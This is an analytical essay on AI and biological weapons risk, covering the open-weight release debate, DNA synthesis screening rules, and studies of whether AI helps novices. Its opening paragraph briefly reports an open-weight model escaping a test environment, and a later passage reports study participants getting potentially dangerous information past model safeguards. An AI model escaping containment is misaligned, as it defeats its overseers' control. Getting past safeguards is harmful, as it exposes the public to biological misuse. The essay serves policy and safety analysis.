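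Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An August article in Tech Policy Press argued against the exemption, partly because Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment, as closed models had done. This dispute is about cyberattacks, so covering every open model would not by itself give the government the evidence on biological risk that NTIA wanted.

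### What open weights offer

The benefit to research is the easiest to demonstrate. People who study how a model arrives at its answers often need its weights and internal signals, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, so nobody can repeat an experiment on them, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. According to the Federation of American Scientists, leading companies' terms of service also prohibit safety research, and outside researchers who do it anyway could face bans or even lawsuits. A company could solve much of this by giving outside researchers deeper access and legal protection, but it would still decide who gets to study its models.

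Open weights also let a hospital or drug company run a model on its own machines, which keeps sensitive data in-house and doesn't require a reliable internet connection. This is harder with the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that these take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and so expect the risk of misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. The same requirements shut out many of the clinics and small laboratories that open release is supposed to help. They can use a smaller model or pay a company to host the large one, but hosting means sending their data to that company.

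Biodefence is the most important part of this case, but there is little evidence that open weights improve it. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders with the weights can adapt a model and respond faster, without depending on a few companies, but their examples come from cybersecurity. In biology, a public health laboratory could adapt an open model to its own outbreak data without waiting for a foreign company's approval. Laboratories outside the United States waited five months for GPT-Rosalind. Edward You, who worked on DNA-screening guidance at the FBI, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI's defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as its threats. But managed access can support many of those uses too. The case for open weights depends on the defenders whom managed access leaves out, and nobody seems to have counted them.

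The largest benefit of open models could be in medicine. 1a3orn argued that if they sped up the cure for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh the harm from even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters. Commenters objected that the letters are the wrong comparison, because the fear is of a pandemic that kills millions. They also doubted that a model could be good enough at biology to help cure cancer and still be useless to an attacker. This second objection is hard to answer, and anyone who expects great medical benefits from open models should probably also expect them to become more dangerous.

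Open release also widens access and spreads power by letting people outside a few companies adapt a model and so have a say in what it should and shouldn't do. Open models allow more variety, whereas products that all depend on one closed model may all fail in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues caution that open weights do little about the concentration of power in computer chips, and that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. Supporters who ask for evidence of marginal risk should therefore expect to be asked how much benefit open release adds.

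### A trade over antitrust law

Most of the leading American companies keep even their older models closed. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed that any company claiming a safe harbour from antitrust law should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations. The safe harbour would legally protect companies when they cooperate against security threats. Companies want it because, according to an August article in Just Security, antitrust law is too unclear for their lawyers to let researchers contact counterparts at rival firms about security problems.

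The proposal is motivated mainly by competition with China, as are Hedlin's article and R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, but it would also determine which models anyone can download. Its effect on biosecurity would depend almost entirely on the evaluations. Evaluators would have to test what a skilled attacker could get out of a model after modifying it, which Tse and colleagues consider a necessary step before any open release of a frontier model. They would also have to be free to fail a model even when the company faces a deadline and its legal protection is at stake. If evaluators met these conditions, many supporters of controlled access could accept the scheme. A dangerous model would stay behind an API, and the company could no longer keep a safe one closed for business reasons alone.

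### Small additions and a rising baseline

The main objection to the marginal-risk test is that small increases in risk can add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If ten releases in a row each raised the yearly chance of a serious attack by 5% over its previous level, together they would raise it by 63%. Each developer compares its model with what is already available, including every earlier release, so no one ever decides whether the total increase is acceptable. Two companies could keep releasing models this way for years, each citing the other's latest model as proof that its own adds almost no risk.

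A single developer can fairly argue that withholding its model changes little once an equally capable one is public. That argument doesn't work for a government, whose rules can affect the whole series of releases. A government could measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as the open models of a particular year, and limit the total increase. It would have to define the limit by capabilities, and the limit would hold only as far as developers abroad respected it. Tse and colleagues suggest a looser approach, in which developers periodically review whether the overall trend has changed the right threshold for release.

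*Beyond the Binary* (2026) would reverse the burden of proof, so that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. With good evidence, this rule and the marginal-risk test would usually lead to the same decision. But the evidence on biological weapons is poor, so the choice of default may matter more in practice than any study done so far. A strict version of the *Beyond the Binary* rule would keep most strong models closed, while a government that waited for proof of marginal risk before restricting models would allow most of them to be released.

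Tse and colleagues recommend varying the amount of testing with an open model's capability. A model more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, with outside audits, while one well behind them would get much lighter checks. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because of its potential for misuse. Selected security partners tested it first, wider access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

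The lighter checks are harder to defend because the best closed models keep improving. A model well behind them in 2028 may be more capable than anything available today. The framework does have fixed red lines for biological threats, and these would matter far more for such a model than its distance from the frontier.

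## The case for controlling synthetic DNA first

Both sides of the argument over open weights rely on DNA suppliers to catch some of the people a model might help. A third group would control the suppliers first, because their checks work whichever AI model a customer used, including models whose weights are already public, which rules about future releases cannot cover.

Staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, make this case in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They and their research partners spent several months assessing more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Sentinel was already funding work on screening, so it had a stake in the answer, but its reasons are sensible. Unlike an order for pipettes,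 an order for DNA shows exactly what the buyer wants to make. Synthetic DNA is also needed to engineer almost any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, whereas controls on more specialised supplies would cover only some pathogens.

Long, accurate DNA is also hard to make at home. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA, 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. A handful of governments could therefore regulate most of the industry.

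The historical record gives this position less support. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so screening would have stopped none of the known attacks. The value of screening depends on future attackers working differently from past ones. IFP also considers it comparably important to control live pathogens.

### What cheaper DNA changes

Scientists who built a virus from scratch in 2002 spent $300,000. The same genetic material would cost less than $1,000 at today's commercial rates, according to IFP. If the two figures are comparable, the price has halved about every three years. The $300,000 may have covered more than the DNA, in which case the price has fallen by less.

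A government or a rich cult could have raised $300,000 in 2002, but most individuals could not. The fall in price therefore matters most for lone attackers and small groups, who are also the people a chatbot might help most. Cheaper DNA does not improve their laboratory skills, and they would still have to turn it into a working virus, then produce and deliver that virus. If lack of money was never what held attackers back, the lower price changes little.

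Cheaper DNA also makes screening harder to pay for. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer's check on one customer cost $14.04. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, so the check would add 7% to 20% to the cost. As DNA prices fall, that percentage rises, and suppliers that skip the check gain a larger advantage. In the same study, AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate and cost $1.18 per customer, which would add less than 2% to the cost of a typical order.

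### Screening orders, customers and machines

Order screening starts with software that compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, the supplier looks more closely at the order and the customer. Orders that match are often legitimate, because people who develop vaccines and tests need DNA from the pathogens they are trying to stop. The software is cheap, and some of it is free. IFP says no supplier in 2026 can credibly claim that checking sequences costs too much.

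Deciding what belongs in the database is harder. About 1,400 known microbes make people ill, but IFP considers only a small minority dangerous enough to threaten national health, farming or security. When IFP published its strategy in June, no government had said in enough detail which sequences suppliers should flag, so suppliers used different lists. A cautious supplier loses honest customers whose orders it wrongly flags, while a permissive one risks penalties if screening becomes compulsory. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which brings together suppliers, software developers and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences to give regulators a common standard.

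In customer screening, the supplier checks whether the buyer is a real scientist with a plausible use for the DNA. It may look at the person's employer and publications, and check their name against sanctions lists. This is easy when the buyer is a professor at a well-known university and harder when it is a new company or a community laboratory. As with vetting by an API provider, a qualified person with bad intentions may pass. Researchers also have to repeat the check with every supplier. Sentinel is supporting work on a credential that researchers could earn once and use with both DNA suppliers and AI platforms. This would save time but raise the same worries about tracking scientists as NTI's similar idea.

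Suppliers can also keep records, so investigators can trace a dangerous sample back to an order that the first check missed. Keeping these records is less intrusive than logging conversations with an AI model, because customers have to send the supplier the sequence anyway.

Benchtop synthesisers complicate screening because they print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees an order. The machine must either screen each job itself or get approval from a screening service first. The manufacturer can vet the buyer, but this reveals little about who will be using the machine five years later. Some laboratories may also have bought one specifically to keep their designs private. IFP says that modern cryptography allows screening even on machines without an internet connection.

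Few of these machines exist so far, but they can make increasingly long DNA. Building in controls now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later. In June, IFP found that nobody was working full-time on securing them. Sentinel still knew of no one doing so in November, according to its update *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026).

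### Why IFP wants 80% of suppliers to screen

IFP argues that screening is useful even if some suppliers don't do it, and compares it with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars were protected. Similarly, a would-be attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen has to consider that an order might bring the police.

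Sentinel worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, on a model to estimate how many suppliers need to take part. The model follows an imaginary attacker through a series of steps, each with its own probability. Fear or the police may stop the attacker before they order anything. If they order, they may reach a supplier that does not screen, or one whose screening fails. A supplier that catches them may report them, and if nobody arrests or discourages them, they may try again.

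In this model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% barely reduces the risk. The benefit rises quickly once the share passes 50% or 60%, and IFP set a goal of more than 80% by 2030. A footnote in the strategy describes this figure as "more of a target than a threshold", although people often quote it as the share of suppliers that must screen. At 75%, the risk would still be much lower than at 30%.

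IFP's other conditions are that 90% of suppliers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, that attackers cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through, and that honest customers can still buy DNA cheaply and without much trouble.

If 80% of suppliers screened and their checks caught nine dangerous orders in ten, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time. That would be poor protection against a pandemic if a refusal had no further consequences, so the case for 80% coverage depends heavily on deterrence and on what the police do with suppliers' reports. There is little evidence on either. The LoJack comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a professional thief steals many cars and risks being tracked each time, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once. By IFP's own model, DNA screening at 2%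 coverage would be almost useless.

The industry is a long way from 80%. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. The true number is probably higher, since some suppliers may screen without advertising it. The 700 also seem to include many firms that don't sell gene-length DNA, but even if all 69 were among IFP's 200 gene-length suppliers, they would make up only about a third of that group. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this largely to a lack of rules, and found that suppliers that don't screen are often not opposed to it.

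Without a legal requirement, suppliers have little incentive to improve their screening. Each one pays for its own checks, but everyone benefits, and a competitor that does not screen can charge less and deliver sooner. IFP concludes that governments have to make screening compulsory. The record of two decades of voluntary effort supports this, although IFP's evidence that current screening is inadequate comes partly from tests withheld from publication for security reasons.

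### The June 2026 open letter

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private companies developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, before any government asked for it. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common safeguards, and the US government issued voluntary guidance a year later. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened, but it accepted suppliers' own statements that they did.

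In a letter on 3 June 2026, a large group of scientists, executives and former officials asked Congress to go further and make screening and record-keeping compulsory for DNA suppliers. They also called for screening of the machines. IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) organised the letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces in full.

The signatories of FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. People who work on or defend open models also signed, including Sayash Kapoor, whose marginal-risk test sets a demanding standard for anyone who wants to restrict weights; Nathan Lambert, who researches open models; and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, which publishes them. Sandbrink, who wrote the 2023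 essay on AI and biological misuse, signed too.

They could agree because the letter takes no position on open weights. It calls the evidence on present-day risk "genuinely mixed" and says support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Someone who thinks chatbots add nothing to the danger can still want suppliers to check who is ordering dangerous DNA.

AI companies give up very little by supporting rules for a different industry. Support from DNA suppliers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies is more impressive, because they would have to do the screening. They also have a commercial reason to want the rules, since many leading suppliers already pay for screening that their competitors can skip. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that large firms can comply more easily than small ones, and that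 badly designed rules could protect large firms from competition. Cheap shared screening tools would reduce this danger.

### The US policy of 5 November 2026

President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 rules by August 2025. The White House published the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new system as much stricter than the old one but with the same basic gap.

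The policy binds people and institutions that receive federal money for life-science research, whether directly or through another institution. They will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from approved companies, called Adherent Suppliers. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Penalties include immediate loss of funding and a ban of up to five years on receiving federal money. The government can also pursue violators under the law against defrauding it.

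To be approved, a supplier must send every order above a minimum length through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. This list helps honest buyers comply, but it is in some tension with IFP's advice to keep attackers unsure which suppliers screen.

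New benchtop synthesisers will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST approves. The 2024 rules covered only the sale of these machines.

The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives the phase-in period as 340 days and includes the views of three American specialists. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. But he is concerned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. This is a serious weakness, because the system depends on NIST's tests and the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

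Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy and expects it to make misuse harder, but found some of its key wording vague and thought the minimum length for screening left a gap. Esvelt regretted that it covers only researchers with federal funding, and hopes suppliers will respond by screening all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new machines, and that it encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones but does not require this. Gronvall's broader objection is that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall considers screening necessary but thinks vaccines and hospital preparedness deserve more money too, partly because they help against natural outbreaks.

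Esvelt's point about funding is probably the most important for preventing attacks. The policy controls what federally funded scientists may buy, and a would-be attacker need not be one of them. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy therefore protects the public mainly through its effect on suppliers. A company that wants university customers has to build a proper screening system, and may then find it simplest to use it for all customers. As NTI notes, nothing requires the company to do so, and a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to start screening.

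### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

A law could cover every supplier. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would require screening by all suppliers that sell to American customers, with audits and tests in which examiners act as attackers. The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

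Neither bill had become law by 12 November. That day, NTI urged their sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends will have to be reintroduced. NTI wants the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. A law would last longer than the November policy, which a future president could withdraw, as Trump withdrew the order behind the 2024 rules. Legislators in New York and California have also introduced screening bills.

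Most other governments have got no further. The table shows the new American policy alongside the position abroad as Mehta and Hopkins, and Zakaria and colleagues, described it in 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Whom the rules cover | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and so their suppliers | Condition of funding | Issued November 2026, full force October 2027 |
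| United Kingdom | Suppliers, users and makers of benchtop machines | Voluntary guidance | Published October 2024 |
| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Binding law | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Suppliers, which would need official approval | Binding law | Bill stalled |

The EU's proposed Biotech Act has the widest reach. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. National governments would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. The British guidance recommends many of the same checks, but suppliers can currently ignore it without breaking the law. IFP says the UK government has named compulsory screening as a priority. New Zealand's plan would make some failures a criminal or regulatory offence. It stalled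 because the bill would also change the country's rules on genetically modified organisms, which are far more controversial than DNA screening.

China has more suppliers of gene-length DNA than any other country but does not require them to screen orders. Its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke Biotech have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and say they screen their orders. American rules may also affect foreign firms that want American customers. According to Mehta and Hopkins, the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. IFP spoke to a supplier in Germany that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. This influence is weakest on firms with no American customers.

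### AI-designed proteins and the limits of screening

The argument for starting with DNA assumes that a supplier's screening works equally well whichever AI model the customer used. In 2025 Microsoft's Paraphrase Project found that this was not quite true, because suppliers' screening software missed some AI-designed versions of hazardous proteins. The researchers disclosed the problem to the people who could fix it, and software developers largely patched it.

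The immediate danger was probably smaller than this sounds. IFP notes that when researchers made a few harmless proteins that had been redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their biological function. It therefore considers AI-designed sequences a less urgent problem than suppliers that don't screen at all. That ranking seemed fair in June, but IFP also expected AI to reduce the margin of safety quickly.

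By November, Sentinel's staff were more worried. Monrad and colleagues wrote that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are improved, and that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. They still expect better tools and rules to make the DNA supply much safer, but wrote that screening might one day become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. This is a significant concession because they had called synthetic DNA the best place to intervene.

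One response is to judge a sequence by what it would do. Fourth Eon, a company that Sentinel helped launch, takes this approach. NIST has also been working on tests of what screening software can detect, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that standards based on such tests would stay useful longer than a fixed list of sequences.

Protein-design tools could also watermark the sequences they produce with a faint, recognisable pattern, so that a supplier or an investigator could tell which tool had made them. This could help trace a dangerous protein to its source, but it could not replace a safety check, because harmless and harmful designs would carry the same mark. Watermarking is easier to enforce through an API. A company that runs a design tool on its own computers can watermark every result, but it can't guarantee this once other people are running their own copies.

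### Screening and controls on models

Screening DNA orders can compensate for some failures of model controls. A supplier can still refuse an order from someone who has stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model, or who learned everything from textbooks. Screening also restricts ordinary science less than keeping a model closed would, since a chemist or doctor adapting an open model doesn't have to deal with a DNA supplier. Anyone who doubts that current models add much risk, or who values open release highly, has good reason to control synthetic DNA first.

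The claim that screening makes model controls unnecessary is harder to defend. Screening can't stop attacks that need no synthetic DNA, which include every known attack so far. Screening software also has to keep up with whatever biological AI tools can design, so releasing a powerful tool can affect how well screening works. Controlling access to the tool for a while would give DNA suppliers time to prepare. Whether such controls, including controls on training data, are practical for biological tools is a separate question.

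IFP wants controls on biological AI models, live pathogens, contract research companies and automated laboratories as well as on synthetic DNA, along with better detection and medical defences. Monrad and colleagues have started a programme on some of the other physical controls, and want better ways to pass warnings of misuse to the police. Zakaria and colleagues treat screening as one imperfect layer among several. A DNA supplier that checks a sequence has different information from an AI company that reads a conversation, so the two are less likely to miss the same attacker than two filters on the same model. They would be more likely to miss the same person if both relied on the same credential.

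The timetable also makes it difficult to rely on screening alone. The November policy will not take full effect until October 2027, and even then it won't cover private buyers. The EU's law is unlikely to apply any sooner. Open models follow the best closed ones so closely that developers will decide several times whether to release weights before screening is compulsory. Until then, they can't assume that a DNA supplier will catch what their own safeguards miss.

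## Does AI help people who could not otherwise make a biological weapon?

A DNA order that a supplier fails to catch is more dangerous if AI has given the customer skills they would otherwise lack. Researchers have tested for this effect by giving beginners hard biology questions, asking people to plan an attack on paper, and seeing what beginners could make in a laboratory. AI helps a great deal with the questions and probably with the plans. In a large laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, AI made little difference to how many beginners finished.

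### Planning studies from 2023 and 2024

The earliest studies used GPT-4 and other models of its time, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used chatbots to help plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet. A 2023 study of Llama 2's released weights also lacked one.

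In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and AI, and randomly gave their teams either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The teams with AI did not produce significantly better plans for a biological attack. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, found no significant benefit either. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students averaged 0.25 points higher.

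Studies of this size can easily miss a modest benefit, but they do show that GPT-4 did not turn amateurs into competent planners, which some people in 2023 had feared it would do.

### Questions and tasks at a computer

Researchers also test the models directly. By 2023, according to Transformer, leading models already had near-perfect scores on two common multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, therefore wrote a harder one. Its Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, which virologists usually learn in the lab. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

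That result surprised even the people who wrote the test. But the test compared a model with experts, so it couldn't show what a beginner would do with the model's answers.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on problems from eight collections, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants used several leading models, while others had the internet alone. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The beginners with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four collections that had expert scores.

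Only ten people in the study answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and they knew which condition they were in. A few also found some of the questions online. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, and the study refutes the claim that a chatbot adds nothing to a search engine.

The study also found that the models often scored higher on their own than the beginners using them did, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information. This weakens the case for API access, although participants were answering test questions, which a filter may be less likely to block than an open request for help making a weapon.

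AI agents can now do some of this work with much less help. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three practical tasks that combine biology with programming, including writing code for a laboratory robot. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested whether agents built on seven leading models could choose and run specialised biological AI tools. Many models scored around 80% when asked which tool would do a given job, but all did worse when the question included a realistic research scenario. The agents could operate the two tools in the study, though most could not do so consistently, and giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help. Closed models often refused the riskier requests. The results suggest that agents are making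 these tools easier to use, but the study did not test whether a beginner could use an agent to design anything dangerous.

### Anthropic's 2025 planning trial

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. This effect was much larger than RAND or OpenAI had found a year earlier, and stronger models are the most likely reason. However, the groups were tiny. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies typically had 8 to 10 participants.

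The 2.53 figure is a ratio of marks, not of the plans' chances of working. A single mistake can make an otherwise excellent plan fail. In an earlier trial, which Anthropic reported in March 2025, even the best plan contained errors that would have made it fail in practice.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology, ran a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial tested something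 closer to an unguarded model than to an ordinary public chatbot.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represent the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers gave participants goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

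Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three of the trial's core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The rate was slightly lower with AI, but the difference is not statistically significant.

With only nine successes in total, though, the main comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because fewer participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

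The other measures suggest a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so a large benefit on the average task is unlikely, at least with those models.

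The result surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

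### Why the results differ

Participants in both Active Site's trial and the computer study by Zhang and colleagues had access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the gap between the results. The gap comes from the kind of work involved. A computer task is finished once someone has the correct answer, but in a laboratory they still have to understand that answer, carry it out by hand and combine it with many other steps over several weeks.

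Small gains at each step of a long task are also hard to detect in the final results. Suppose a job has ten independent steps and AI raises the chance of completing each one from 70% to 75%. The chance of finishing the whole job then doubles, from about 3% to 6%. But in a trial with 75 people in each group, about four would succeed with AI and two without, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. The Active Site results, with a slight lead at almost every step and none at the end, are roughly consistent with such an effect, but also with a very small one.

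Beginners may not know what to ask, and they can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model. The AI group's opinion of the models fell over the eight weeks, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Writing a plan falls between answering questions and running an experiment. A plan combines many answers, but nobody has to carry it out, so a grader may miss a problem that would be obvious in the laboratory. The same model could therefore outperform virologists on a test, more than double the marks for a plan, and still leave most beginners unable to complete the laboratory work.

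Some of the failures in Active Site's trial were also due to the models. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on one task that began with a choice participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded at the task, so poor lab skills seemed to be the problem. However, many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable approach was 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

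The models had often given bad advice at this point. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They don't claim that better advice would have given everyone a 41% success rate, which would be an overestimate because people who found a workable approach were probably more capable in other ways too. The reanalysis still weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that the need for manual skill will protect the public however good the models become.

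The 5.2% figure is therefore best treated as a result for mid-2025. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts without the reanalysis, and the models have improved a great deal since. In September, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. Repeating the trial with current models would be one of the most useful experiments on this subject.

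### Tacit knowledge

Much of the argument is about tacit knowledge, meaning skills and intuitions that people have but find hard to write down. The standard reason for doubting that a chatbot could help an amateur make a weapon is that written instructions can't replace this knowledge.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together very different abilities. Some is muscle memory, some is expert judgement that people could write down but mostly haven't, and some exists only in teams whose members know different things. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but that adapting a procedure to new equipment takes months or years and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years.

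They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international genetic engineering competition each year. But most of those students had teachers, so the numbers don't show that someone working alone could learn the same things from a computer.

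Active Site's trial supports both sides of the debate. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive without any teaching, which many experts had expected to require a mentor. Yet more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even in a laboratory that was already built and stocked. Beginners seem to learn individual techniques fairly quickly but struggle to carry out a long series of them.

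AI may help most with expert judgement, which takes people longest to acquire. Jasper Götting, who worked on the virology test at SecureBio, suggested to the publication Transformer that experts call some knowledge "tacit" because people need years of experience to connect so many separate facts and keep them in mind. A language model can connect those facts without that experience, so if Götting is right, a beginner could learn the manual skills in weeks and get much of the judgement from a model. That would make the barrier much smaller, but the beginner would still need to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help.

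Robots could eventually do some of the manual work as well. Commercial "cloud laboratories" already run experiments for remote customers, though Transformer reported in early 2026 that many procedures were still too complicated to automate fully.

### Beginners and trained biologists

Whether AI helps beginners or biologists more depends on what is measured. Zhang and colleagues found a large gain on written tasks for beginners, who have the most to learn, but beginners gained little in the laboratory. Biologists have fewer gaps in their knowledge to fill, but they can use the answers AI gives them and discard the bad ones.

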